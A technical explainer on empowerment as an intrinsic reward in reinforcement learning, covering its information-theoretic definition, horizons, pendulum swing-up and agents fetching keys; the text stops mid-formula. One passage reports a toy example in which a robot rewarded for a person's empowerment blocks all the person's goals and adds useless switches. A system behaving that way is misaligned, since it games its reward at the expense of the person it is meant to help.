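# Empowerment as a reward: how agents learn to fetch keys, open doors and clear the way for others

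## What empowerment is and how it becomes a reward

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its own future. An agent here is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot or a character in a game. The unit is the bit. An agent has zero bits if nothing it does makes a difference it can perceive, one bit if it can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable outcomes, two bits if it can reliably bring about any of four, and so on. The calculation doesn't require a goal, which is why the measure interests artificial intelligence researchers. An agent rewarded for being in situations where its empowerment is high has something to work towards even when nobody has given it a task.

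The measure originated at the University of Hertfordshire in 2005. Designers of adaptive systems usually write a new utility function for every task. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single function that would fit any agent with sensors and actuators. Their examples were the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group, the money in a bank account and "mobility" in the board game Othello, which is the number of moves open to a player. Having more of any of these gives the agent more options. Their companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), summarizes this as a rule of thumb, "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

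*Empowerment*, a later introduction to the field by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), opens by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle nearby. Fetching a corkscrew is an instrumental step, an action that has no value in itself but makes later states better. Much of the interest in empowerment comes from agents that discover such steps, like picking up a key or opening a door, without any reward for the step itself.

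### States, actions and rewards

Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step the world is in some state $s$. The agent takes an action $a$, the world moves to a next state $s'$ (possibly at random, with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$), and the agent receives a number, the reward $r$. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward,

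$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.5$ a reward three steps away counts for an eighth of its face value. At 0.95 it counts for about 86%.

Normally $r$ is a task reward, such as points in a game. This works badly when points are rare. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player moves between rooms collecting keys and torches, and scores only by finding an object or reaching the exit. An agent that starts out acting at random almost never gets that far, so it has almost no reward to learn from. An intrinsic reward, such as empowerment, depends on the agent's situation rather than on success at a set task, so the agent can receive it at every step.

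The standard toy environment is the gridworld, a board of square cells. The agent can stay put or move north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The state is the agent's cell plus anything else that can change, such as the position of a box or whether the agent is carrying a key.

### Control counted in bits

Empowerment is defined using three quantities from information theory. The entropy of a random variable, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, is the uncertainty about its value. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, $n$ equally likely outcomes have $\log_2 n$ bits, and a certain outcome has zero. Mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, is how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. Information theory grew out of the study of communication, where a sender transmits a signal $X$ through a channel and a receiver gets a possibly garbled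 signal $Y$. How much information gets through depends partly on how often the sender uses each signal. The channel capacity is the largest mutual information the sender can achieve by choosing these frequencies.

Klyubin and colleagues treat the world itself as the channel. The agent's action is the signal sent and what the agent perceives afterwards is the signal received. In terms of states, the empowerment of $s$ is

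$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s),$$

where $A$ is the action, $S'$ the state that follows, and $p(a)$ ranges over all ways of mixing the available actions. (The original has a sensor reading in place of $S'$. The two coincide when the agent perceives the whole state.)

The mutual information splits into two terms:

$$I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s).$$

The first term is variety, the uncertainty about the next state when the agent's action is unknown. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the action is known. Subtracting the second from the first removes the variety that the agent did not cause. If a coin in the corner of the room keeps flipping itself, the next state is uncertain by one bit whether or not the action is known, so the agent gets no credit. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, calls the two ingredients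 variety and controllability.

In a deterministic world the second term is zero, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, as Salge and colleagues show. From an open cell of the gridworld, the five actions lead to five different cells, so one-step empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put. That leaves three outcomes, so empowerment is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. If the agent picked its five actions equally often in the corner, it would stay where it was three times in five, and its actions would carry only 1.37 bits. It reaches the maximum in the formula, 1.58 bits, by choosing actions so that the three outcomes are equally likely.

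In a noisy case, a two-way switch controls a lamp, which goes to the chosen state 90% of the time and to the opposite state the other 10%. The best mix is to push the switch each way half the time, which makes the lamp's state uncertain by one bit. Once the push is known, the remaining uncertainty is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.47$ bits, so empowerment is 0.53 bits. A 10% failure rate removes almost half the control because the lamp's state doesn't reveal which pushes failed.

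Visible failures lose much less information than hidden ones. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, consider an interface that has a 0.9 probability of delivering whichever of two goals a person is pursuing. When it fails, the failure looks the same for both goals, so the interface transmits 0.9 bits.

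A state with more options can have less empowerment if their outcomes are unreliable. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares a state with two reliable outcomes to one with three unreliable outcomes, where each choice leads to its intended outcome with probability 23/30 and to each of the other two with probability 7/60. The first state has one bit of empowerment. The second has 1.58 bits of variety minus 1.02 bits of unpredictability, which leaves about 0.57 bits.

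### How far ahead to look

Looking one step ahead rarely shows how useful a position is, so most studies measure the effect of actions over several steps. The number of steps is called the horizon. On an open grid, an agent can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells within $n$ steps, which is 5 cells for one step, 13 for two and 61 for five.

Klyubin and colleagues put a box into such a grid and computed five-step empowerment around it. Far from the box, the value is $\log_2 61 = 5.93$ bits. If the box is immovable, the value drops to as little as 5.86 bits nearby, because the box blocks some paths. If the agent can push the box, the value rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the final state now includes the box's position and the agent can reach about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. This gain disappears if the agent cannot perceive the box. The formula was the same in every version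 and has no term for boxes, so the pushable box raised empowerment only by giving the agent more final states to choose between. A key can raise it in the same way.

Too short a horizon hides this sort of value. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives a minimal example. The agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. Nothing visible happens after the first choice, and after the second the world shows 1 if the choices differed and 0 if they matched. Measured one step at a time, neither action carries any information about what follows it, but over both steps the pair carries one bit. Picking up a key a long way from the door has the same structure.

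A horizon that is too long can be just as uninformative. In an empty 5×5 grid, an agent with eight steps can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores $\log_2 25 = 4.64$ bits and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Similarly, if the horizon is long enough for the agent to fetch the key from anywhere and still reach every place the key opens, already holding the key may add little to the score.

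Some studies replace the fixed horizon with a discount factor $\gamma$. Ji and colleagues measure the agent's influence on the state at a random stopping time, which is on average one step ahead when $\gamma = 0.5$ and 19 steps ahead when $\gamma = 0.95$. In an 8×8 grid with a wall and a doorway, empowerment is high in the middle of each room and at the doorway when $\gamma = 0.5$. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the high values are concentrated around the doorway.

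Another choice is whether the agent may react to what it observes along the way. The original definition uses action sequences fixed in advance, which the agent carries out "blindly" (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008, *Keep Your Options Open*). Suppose the first step drops an agent at random into one of two rooms. Pushing a lever up lights a lamp in the left room, pushing it down does so in the right room, and both rooms lead to the same corridor. An agent that must choose its push beforehand lights the lamp half the time whichever way it pushes, so it has zero bits of control over the lamp. An agent that can see which room it is in before pushing can decide whether the lamp is lit, so it has one bit of control.

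To cover such cases, Ji and colleagues replace the action sequence with a "skill", a label that the policy takes as an extra input and that selects one whole way of reacting. Another route, which *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) traces to a 2011 thesis by Philippe Capdepuy, keeps the actions but uses a version of mutual information that runs only from actions to later observations. The reactive form of empowerment is never smaller than the fixed-sequence form, but Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would take far more computation. That may well hold for an agent alone in a predictable maze, but it is less plausible when the agent is a person who watches a robot and responds, which is why Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the reactive form for people.

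Empowerment is hard to compute even without feedback. An agent choosing among five actions at each of ten steps has nearly ten million possible sequences. Exact calculation works for small grids, and a closed formula works for some physical systems with Gaussian noise, but large environments need learned estimates.

### From a score for states to a reward

The definition gives each state a number, its empowerment. The designer sets the agent's reward at every step to the empowerment of its current state, $r_t = \mathcal{E}(s_t)$, and uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximises the discounted total reward.

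Two distributions over actions are easy to confuse here. One is the mix $p(a)$ that achieves the maximum in the definition. It is used to measure empowerment, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls it a "probing policy". The other is the policy the agent follows when it acts. Salge and colleagues stress that the two differ, because the agent works out how it could affect the world without having to carry out any of those actions. Klyubin and colleagues suggest imagining the agent with its controller removed, so that only the body and what it could do are left to study.

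The resulting behaviour can look passive. In an empty 5×5 grid, the policy that Ji and colleagues trained moves to the central cell, which has the highest empowerment, so leaving would not increase its reward.

That central agent has plenty of what Ji and colleagues call potential empowerment, which is empowerment in the original sense, a maximum over all ways of acting and so a property of the state. Effective empowerment is the information that a particular way of acting carries into future states, with no maximum taken, so an agent that always stays put has none. Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiker on a mountain. An agent seeking potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where every trail is open, while one maximising effective empowerment goes down the trails, taking a different one for each skill.

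They also give a small example with three skills in a state where three actions lead to three different places. If every skill picks its action at random, the skills are indistinguishable and carry zero bits. If each skill always takes a different action, they carry $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. Potential empowerment is 1.58 bits in both cases because it does not depend on what the agent has learned.

According to Ji and colleagues, the methods that scale to images and continuous control maximise effective empowerment, although some of the papers describe their work as empowerment without distinguishing the effective kind from the potential kind. The difference matters when interpreting an experiment, because a reward for potential empowerment encourages an agent to get the key, while a reward for effective empowerment encourages it to use its options in ways that leave recognisably different results.

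Discounting explains why an agent may accept a temporary drop in empowerment to reach a place where it has more. Suppose an agent is in a cell where empowerment is 2 bits, and reaching a cell with 3 bits means crossing two cells with 1 bit each. If it receives its empowerment as reward at every step, then at $\gamma = 0.95$ staying gives a discounted total of 40 and going gives about 55, so the agent goes. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the totals are 4 and 3.5, so it stays. The discount factor is separate from the horizon used to compute empowerment, so an agent can count options many steps ahead and still discount future reward too heavily to move to where those options are.

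Salge and colleagues hypothesised that empowerment produces behaviour useful for a range of goals, which would make a high-empowerment state a good place to wait for a task. They noted an obvious exception, which is that the agent will not seek out the state somebody wants if that state has low empowerment. Ji and colleagues have now proved part of the hypothesis. In a world with finitely many states, where the later task's rewards are random and favour no state over another, the mutual information gives a lower bound on how well the agent can do on average by picking the best of its skills.

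The guarantee holds only under fairly strict assumptions. In a continuous space, an agent may be able to reach any number of distinguishable end points that lie very close together. Its empowerment is then huge, but it has almost no influence over any reward that varies smoothly. If the rewards depend on things the agent's skills do not affect, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. So empowerment can be a reasonable stand-in for readiness when the states used to describe the world roughly match what people care about, but the designer has to choose those states because the mathematics does not determine them.

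### Novelty, surprise and control

Curiosity rewards an agent for seeing new things, making wrong predictions or improving its predictions, so the reward shrinks as the agent learns its surroundings. An empowerment reward stays just as high in a place the agent knows perfectly. Salge and colleagues therefore call empowerment a complement to curiosity, since it picks out preferred states once the agent knows how its surroundings work and is not designed to make the agent explore. The difference is clearest with noise. A screen of random static can hold an agent that seeks prediction errors indefinitely, but empowerment subtracts the uncertainty that remains after the action, so the static cancels out. Another intrinsic reward, the maximum occupancy principle, normally adds that uncertainty instead, as Kiefer sets it out. Belikov points out that an agent seeking empowerment can get stuck flipping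 a switch with many settings, because the switch offers variety and responds reliably, and he compares this to people hooked on computer games. He proposes giving the agent a limited supply of energy, so that its control decays unless it leaves the switch to recharge.

### Rewarding one agent for another's empowerment

The reward described so far is for an agent's control over its own future, and nothing in it makes the agent useful to anyone else. Belikov describes two agents that earn high empowerment by sending each other random messages and replying predictably, without accomplishing anything.

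A small change to the set-up gives a very different incentive. Compute the empowerment of one agent, say a person, and pay it as reward to another, the assistant:

$$r_{\text{assistant}} = \mathcal{E}_{\text{person}}(s).$$

The actions in the formula are now the person's, and the assistant gets a higher reward when the person could bring about more outcomes. If a locked door keeps the person out of half the building, unlocking it raises the assistant's reward, and so does fetching the key first. The assistant doesn't need to guess where the person wants to go. This is the main difference from goal inference, in which an assistant uses the person's actions to estimate what they want and then helps with that. Some studies use a simpler substitute called choice, the number or variety of states that the other agent will reach.

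Empowerment is harder to measure when an assistant is present, because the result of a person's action also depends on how the assistant responds. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues handle this by fixing the assistant's policy and averaging over its actions, which makes the assistant part of the channel through which the person acts. The same person in the same room can then have high or low empowerment, depending on the assistant's policy.

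Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show how this reward can go wrong. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three time steps. Under one policy, the robot makes all four goals attainable, which allows 13 distinguishable courses of events (four goals at three possible arrival times, plus never arriving). The person's empowerment is then $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits. Under the other policy, the robot blocks every goal and connects a board of seven switches that do nothing. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows $8^3 = 512$ courses of events, or 9 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment chooses the second policy, and the person attains none of the goals.

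The example is artificial, and a designer can prevent this particular failure by leaving the switches out of the state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* allows for this by including a "sensor" in its definition that selects which parts of the future count. But someone has to choose those parts, and the reward can depend heavily on that choice even though it specifies no goal.

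## Balancing a pendulum: empowerment in control theory

A pendulum on a motor is a standard test for controllers. The rod starts hanging down, and the motor is too weak to lift it in one go. The controller has to swing it back and forth until it has enough energy to reach the top, and then keep it from falling. Designers usually specify the upright position as the goal. But a controller that maximises only its own empowerment, with no reward for angle or height, will often swing the rod up and balance it anyway, because small pushes have large effects near the top. The formula for empowerment in continuous systems makes this precise.

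### The capacity of a linear system

Counting reachable states works in a gridworld but not for a pendulum, because a motor that can apply any torque can move the pendulum to infinitely many angles. Salge and colleagues point out that the channel capacity may then be infinite, since a single real number read without error can carry unlimited information. A useful calculation needs noise, which makes nearby outcomes indistinguishable, and a limit on how hard the agent can push.

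The simplest case is a linear system. Control theorists write $x$ for the state and $u$ for the control:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t.$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes by itself and $B$ describes how the control enters. Applying the rule $T$ times gives a final state that depends on all $T$ controls. Stack these controls into one long vector $u$, put the matrices that multiply them side by side, and add noise $\eta$:

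$$x_T = A^T x_0 + G u + \eta, \qquad G = [A^{T-1}B \;\; \dots \;\; AB \;\; B].$$

The first term is the same whatever the agent does, so it shifts the outcome without carrying information. We assume that the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. If it doesn't, we can rescale the state so that it does. The power limit caps the average squared length of $u$ at $P$.

A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits $G$ into separate channels. Each channel is a pattern of controls over time that moves the final state in one direction, at right angles to the directions of the other channels. The singular value $g$ is the channel's gain, meaning how far the final state moves per unit of control. If the agent varies a pattern with power $p$, the final state varies with variance $g^2p$ on top of the noise. Adding up the channels gives the empowerment:

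$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{\sum p_i \le P} \; \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{g_i^2\, p_i}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

(Salge and colleagues write $g$ instead of $g^2$ in the formula, but variance grows with the square of the gain.) With $p = \sigma^2 = 1$, a channel with gain 2 carries 1.16 bits and one with gain 4 carries 2.04 bits.

Water-filling is the best way to divide the power among the channels. It works like pouring an amount $P$ of water into a tank whose floor has height $\sigma^2/g_i^2$ under channel $i$, so strong channels have a low floor. The depth of water over each channel is the power it should get. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and gains of 4 and 1, the floors are at 0.06 and 1, so the first 0.94 units of power all go to the strong channel, and the two channels share anything beyond that equally.

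Control theory has its own name for the matrix behind these gains. Multiplying $G$ by its transpose gives

$$GG^\top = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} A^k B B^\top (A^\top)^k,$$

which is the controllability Gramian over $T$ steps. Its eigenvalues are the squared gains. If one of them is zero, no sequence of controls can move the state in that direction. Otherwise, moving the final state by one unit in a direction with gain $g$ takes at least $1/g^2$ units of control energy. Empowerment is therefore high when the agent can move the state cheaply in several directions. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) describes it as generalising controllability in an information-theoretic sense.

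### Why the top is special

In a linear system, $G$ does not depend on the starting state $x_0$, so every state has the same empowerment, and an agent that maximises it has no reason to prefer one state to another. Any preference has to come from nonlinearity, which makes the response to a push vary from state to state.

For a pendulum at angle $\theta$ from upright, gravity contributes an angular acceleration of $\omega^2 \sin\theta$, where $\omega^2$ is the strength of gravity divided by the length of the rod. A small deviation $\delta$ from the path the pendulum would otherwise take then obeys

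$$\ddot{\delta} = \omega^2 \cos(\theta)\,\delta.$$

At the top the cosine is 1, so gravity enlarges the deviation, while at the bottom it is −1, so gravity pulls the rod back. Suppose the motor gives a kick of 0.1 radians per second to a rod about 1.1 metres long, for which $\omega$ is 3 per second. After half a second, the kick has moved the rod 0.071 radians if it started at the top and 0.033 if it started at the bottom. After a full second, it has moved the rod 0.33 and 0.005 radians respectively. The kick is the same in both places, but the motor's gain is much larger at the top. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) write out $G$ for three time steps, and it depends on the state only through a single cosine.

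In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) connect this to the Lyapunov exponents, the rates $\lambda$ at which small disturbances grow (as $e^{\lambda t}$) or shrink. In a nonlinear system, the entries of $G$ are the derivatives of the final state with respect to each control. By the chain rule, these are products of local rates of change along the path the system would follow without any control. Products of the same kind define the Lyapunov exponents, so over a long horizon the gains grow at those rates in the directions that the controls can affect. Once the signal is well above the noise, each unstable direction adds about $1.44\lambda$ bits of empowerment per second of horizon, or 4.3 bits for the pendulum above. The agent therefore seeks states where disturbances grow quickly, provided it can cause those disturbances itself.

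This argument depends on where the noise comes from. If all of it entered through the motor, the instability at the top would magnify the noise exactly as much as the control, and the upright position would have no more empowerment than the hanging one. Tiomkin and colleagues therefore add a fixed amount of noise to the observation of the final state, which limits how finely the agent can tell final states apart.

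The result also depends on the strength of the motor. Suppose one state has gains of 4 and 0.5, another has gains of 2 and 2, and $\sigma^2 = 1$. With a total power of 0.1, the first state has 0.69 bits of empowerment and the second has 0.26. With a power of 10, the first has 3.81 bits and the second has 4.39. An agent with little power does best where it has one very strong channel, but with more power it can use both channels and prefers the state with equal gains. Salge and colleagues found the same reversal in the pendulum. At high power, a new ridge of empowerment appears around the hanging position, and the controller leaves the pendulum there. They compare this to using a bigger hammer, since a strong motor can move the pendulum anywhere from the bottom without clever manoeuvres.

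None of this guarantees that the agent will find the top. Many of these controllers are greedy, meaning they choose the state with the highest empowerment among those reachable in the next instant. In a maze, such a controller stops at the first local peak in empowerment. A moving pendulum can't stop where it is, so it sometimes has to pass through states with lower empowerment, and in this case that carries it on to higher ones. Salge and colleagues considered it an open question which systems have this property.

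### From one pendulum to three

Tiomkin and colleagues gave their controller the exact equations of motion. With torque capped at 1 newton metre and a horizon of half a second, the controller drove a single pendulum at full strength for about 13 seconds until it reached the top, then held it there with very small torques. It also balanced a pole hinged to a moving cart, and a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its two links. The researchers compared empowerment with two related measures of sensitivity, which brought the single pendulum up in about 10 seconds. They did not compare empowerment with other learning methods, but they note that the trajectories resemble those from optimal control with a reward designed for the top position.

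*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) had already compared an empowerment controller with an optimal controller whose explicit goal was the upright position. Looking three steps ahead, the empowerment controller moved the pendulum in nearly the same way. In the paper's harder tests, the setup gave the controller more help. For the acrobot, two links with a motor at the joint between them, the researchers supplied a "balance" action that works only near a handstand. The empowerment controller brought the acrobot into that position and selected the action. In the bicycle test, no action had any effect after a fall, so the controller had a direct incentive to stay up. The researchers also had to set the horizon, the time step and the noise for each system by trial and error.

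Zhao and colleagues dropped the assumption that the agent knows the equations. They trained neural networks to predict the final state from the starting state and a sequence of controls, and forced the prediction to be linear in the controls. The networks thus produce an estimate of $G$ for every state, and water-filling turns it into a reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The method, called Latent-GCE, extends *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, in which Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019) swung up a pendulum using only camera images.

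They mainly compared Latent-GCE with two methods that estimate a lower bound on mutual information. All three learned to keep a ball near the centre of a box, but only Latent-GCE consistently balanced the pendulum. One of the other two methods comes from *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017), which reports that its policy reliably swings up a pendulum. In that experiment, the method had access to the pendulum's equations and could differentiate them, which may explain the different results.

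On the cart and pole, Latent-GCE learned about as fast as an agent rewarded at every step for how close the pole was to upright, and performed about as well in the end. It also kept a hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, standing for 200 steps. The comparison there was much weaker, since the only baseline was a random policy, which fell over.

More recent tests are less favorable to empowerment as the sole objective. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, used a planner that simulates many control sequences, carries out the first step of the best one, and then plans again. They compared empowerment, a task reward for keeping the pendulum within 0.1 radians of upright, and a combination of the two. The table gives the share of time the pendulum spent upright after the initial swing-up, averaged over 10 runs, with the range across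 four planning algorithms.

| System | Task reward alone | Empowerment alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | Failed | 23–59% | 78–100% |
| Cart and pole | Failed | 22–81% | 60–100% |
| Double pendulum | Failed | 0–3% | 0–86% |

The task reward fails by itself because the planner almost never samples a sequence of actions that reaches the top, so nearly every plan scores zero. Empowerment distinguishes between those plans, but by itself it doesn't hold the rod within the narrow range that counts as success. Empowerment therefore seems more useful as a guide towards a sparse goal than as a replacement for one.

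Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, also found that empowerment works less well as links are added to the pendulum. They measured the height of the tip at the end of a run, on a scale from 0 (hanging) to 1 (upright). The linear formula for empowerment scored 0.9996 on the cart and pole, 0.54 on a double pendulum and 0.34 on a triple pendulum. Their own measure, which adds up the positive Lyapunov exponents directly, scored above 0.99 on all three. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because their measure was used with a planner and empowerment was not. But when Chung and colleagues used empowerment with a planner, it still almost never balanced the double pendulum.

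These failures don't necessarily contradict the earlier success of Tiomkin and colleagues. Their double pendulum had its motor at the middle joint, while Shah and Tiomkin put it at the base. The result also depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent looks. Chung and colleagues found that a longer horizon does not steadily improve performance, and that nobody has a general way to choose the right one.

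They also dropped a hopper from a height. Their controller recovered from the fall without any reward for doing so. The hopper settled in a crouch, which gives it more control by the controller's measure, though a designer might have expected it to stand up straight, as the pendulum does.

### Steering and safety

Zhao and colleagues suggest that high empowerment implies safety, because an agent with many options can act to avoid a bad outcome. They tested this with a ball that had to get past a wall through either a short, narrow tunnel or a wide one further from the direct route. Adding empowerment to the reward for reaching the goal shifted the agent's preference toward the wide tunnel, and giving empowerment more weight shifted it further.

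The pendulum is a counterexample to any general claim of this kind. If the motor cuts out, an upright rod falls, while a hanging one stays where it is. The formula assumes that the agent will keep its controls for the whole horizon, and it counts harmful outcomes the same as harmless ones.

Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, deal with the second problem by counting only the states a vehicle can reach without a collision. They take the logarithm of the volume of those states and multiply it by a reward for approaching the target. The volume depends on speed as well as position, since a fast drone near a wall has few ways to avoid it. In simulation, a drone trained with the ordinary navigation reward completed 82 of 100 courses. A drone trained with the most cautious version of the new reward completed 99, but its average time to clear the obstacle was 7.63 seconds, up from 6.56.

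This is a large improvement over an agent that also had a reason to avoid crashes, since a collision ended its run. But Daubt and Redder did not test for statistical significance or compare their reward with established safety methods, some of which guarantee that a vehicle stays within a set of safe states. Their reward offers no such guarantee. The designer must also define what counts as a collision, so the idea of harm comes from outside the empowerment calculation.

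### What a local approximation misses

The matrix $G$ describes how the final state responds to slight changes in the controls. This description works well for a pendulum with a weak motor, whose motion changes smoothly, but badly when something new suddenly becomes possible. Salge and colleagues note, for instance, that it blurs the increase in empowerment from the pushable box.

A key is a harder case because, from a metre away, slightly changing the agent's movements leaves the key on the floor and the door locked. The derivative of the door's position with respect to the agent's controls is zero, so $G$ doesn't reflect how close the agent is to the key. A longer horizon might bring the key within reach, but it also makes the linear approximation less accurate. The 2012 experiments avoided linearisation by trying every sequence of a few fixed actions. This method can capture sudden changes,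 but even five steps with three actions required 243 sequences.

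## Fetching a key for one's own use

In a small grid, a computer can calculate empowerment without linearising, so a key several steps away can affect the score. Ji and colleagues tested this on a 5×5 grid with walls. The agent starts at the bottom of a hallway, in cell (4,2), and the key is at the top, in cell (0,2). The agent can enter some cells only if it is carrying the key. It has no task and gets no reward for touching the key. The trained policy walks up the hallway, picks up the key and goes to the centre of the grid, cell (2,2).

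The agent has seven actions: the four moves, staying put, picking up the key and dropping it. The last two work only at (0,2), but otherwise no action ever fails. The state records whether the agent has the key.

To calculate empowerment, the researchers drew 1,000 random reward functions for each starting state and solved for the behaviour that maximises each one. This produced varied skills, such as going straight to a particular corner and staying there. They then used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method for finding channel capacity, to calculate how often to use each skill so that the agent's later state gives as much information as possible about which skill it followed. The resulting amount of information is a lower bound on the state's empowerment, because random sampling can miss some skills. The researchers used this lower bound as the reward in Q-learning, a standard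 reinforcement learning algorithm, with a discount factor of 0.99.

The designers built in a pick-up action and a state variable for the key, but nothing that marks the key as valuable. They also supplied the exact rules of the world. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) pursues the same objective on a larger scale.

### Where the key's value comes from

In a simplified version of the grid, the agent can enter only the five hallway cells until it has the key, and then it can enter all 25 cells. For each point on the agent's route, the table shows how many states it could be in three steps later. A state is the agent's cell plus whether it has the key.

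| Position | Has key | States reachable in 3 steps | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,2), start | No | 4 | 2.00 |
| (3,2) | No | 5 | 2.32 |
| (2,2), centre | No | 6 | 2.58 |
| (1,2) | No | 9 | 3.17 |
| (0,2), key's cell | No | 13 | 3.70 |
| (0,2) | Yes | 17 | 4.09 |
| (1,2) | Yes | 21 | 4.39 |
| (2,2), centre | Yes | 22 | 4.46 |

At the start, the key is five actions away (four moves and a pick-up), so it adds no reachable states. From the centre, the agent has just enough actions to reach the key and pick it up, which adds a sixth state. At the key's cell, picking it up takes one action and leaves two for moving, which adds nine states in which the agent has the key. The value of the closed cells thus spreads back to the key and then down the hallway.

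The score rises at every step of this route, so even an agent that only looks for a better neighbouring state would fetch the key. With a one-step horizon, this agent would have no reason to move up the hallway, because every cell above the start scores $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits until the agent has the key. An agent that adds up future rewards still fetches the key, because it scores 2.32 bits at every step afterwards.

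Fetching a key can also mean giving up a good position for a while. Suppose the agent currently earns $e$ bits per step. Getting the key takes $n$ steps at a lower score $d$, after which the agent earns $e'$ bits per step forever. Going is better than staying if

$$d\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} + e'\,\frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} > \frac{e}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma^n > \frac{e-d}{e'-d}.$$

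For example, an agent might receive 4 bits of empowerment per step in an open room, with a key down a narrow passage. The round trip to fetch the key takes nine steps at 2 bits each, and the agent then receives 5 bits per step. Fetching the key gives a higher discounted return than staying if $\gamma^9$ is more than 2/3, which requires a discount factor $\gamma$ above about 0.956. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 therefore fetches the key, while one with 0.95 leaves it.

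### Why looking further ahead can hide the key

As the horizon grows, the key becomes more valuable, then less. In the simplified grid, having the key raises the score of the centre cell by 0.74 bits with a one-step horizon and by 1.87 bits with three steps. The gain falls to 1 bit with five steps and 0.32 bits with seven. With nine it is zero, because nine steps are enough to fetch the key from the centre and still reach any cell in the grid. From eleven steps onwards, every state scores $\log_2 30 = 4.91$ bits, so the agent loses nothing by never fetching the key.

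Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, found the same flattening in a larger gridworld, where 32-step empowerment was nearly uniform. They replaced the single horizon with a weighted sum over many horizons,

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s) = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \lambda^k\, \mathcal{E}_{k+1}(s),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{k+1}$ is empowerment over $k+1$ steps, $H$ is the length of an episode and $\lambda$ is at most 1. They used $\lambda = 0.95$. An agent with the key gets credit for it in the short-horizon terms, even when the long-horizon terms are equal.

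The random stopping time that Ji and colleagues use has a similar effect. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 99 steps ahead on average, but there is always a 1% chance of stopping at the next step, so being able to enter the closed cells immediately is worth slightly more than being able to enter them later. This is probably why their agent fetches the key despite the long average horizon.

### Empowered states as central states

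Ji and colleagues describe the agent's final position as the most central state in the world. They don't mean the middle of the floor, because an agent at (2,2) without the key is just as close to that.

Their definition starts from the futures available at a state. Each way of behaving gives a probability distribution over where the agent will be at the random stopping time. Let $\mathcal{P}(s)$ be the set of all such distributions that the agent can produce from $s$. The distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, which is zero if they are identical. The researchers prove that

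$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \min_q \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s)} D(p\,\|\,q).$$

The distribution $q$ that achieves the minimum is the centre of the set of available futures, because its distance to the farthest member is as small as possible. Empowerment is that distance, or the radius of the set. For the lamp with a switch that works 90% of the time, the two extreme futures are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Both lie 0.53 bits from the centre, (0.5, 0.5), which matches the earlier calculation. The key lets the agent stay in the closed cells for a long time, and these futures are far from any it could produce in the hallway.

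A companion result expresses empowerment as time saved. Suppose the agent makes repeated attempts to end up in some state $x$, starting again from $s$ each time. Let $H(x)$ be the number of attempts it needs if it picks a skill at random each time, and $H(x \mid z)$ the number if it always uses skill $z$. Then

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \mathbb{E}[H(x)] - \log_2 \mathbb{E}[H(x \mid z)]\big],$$

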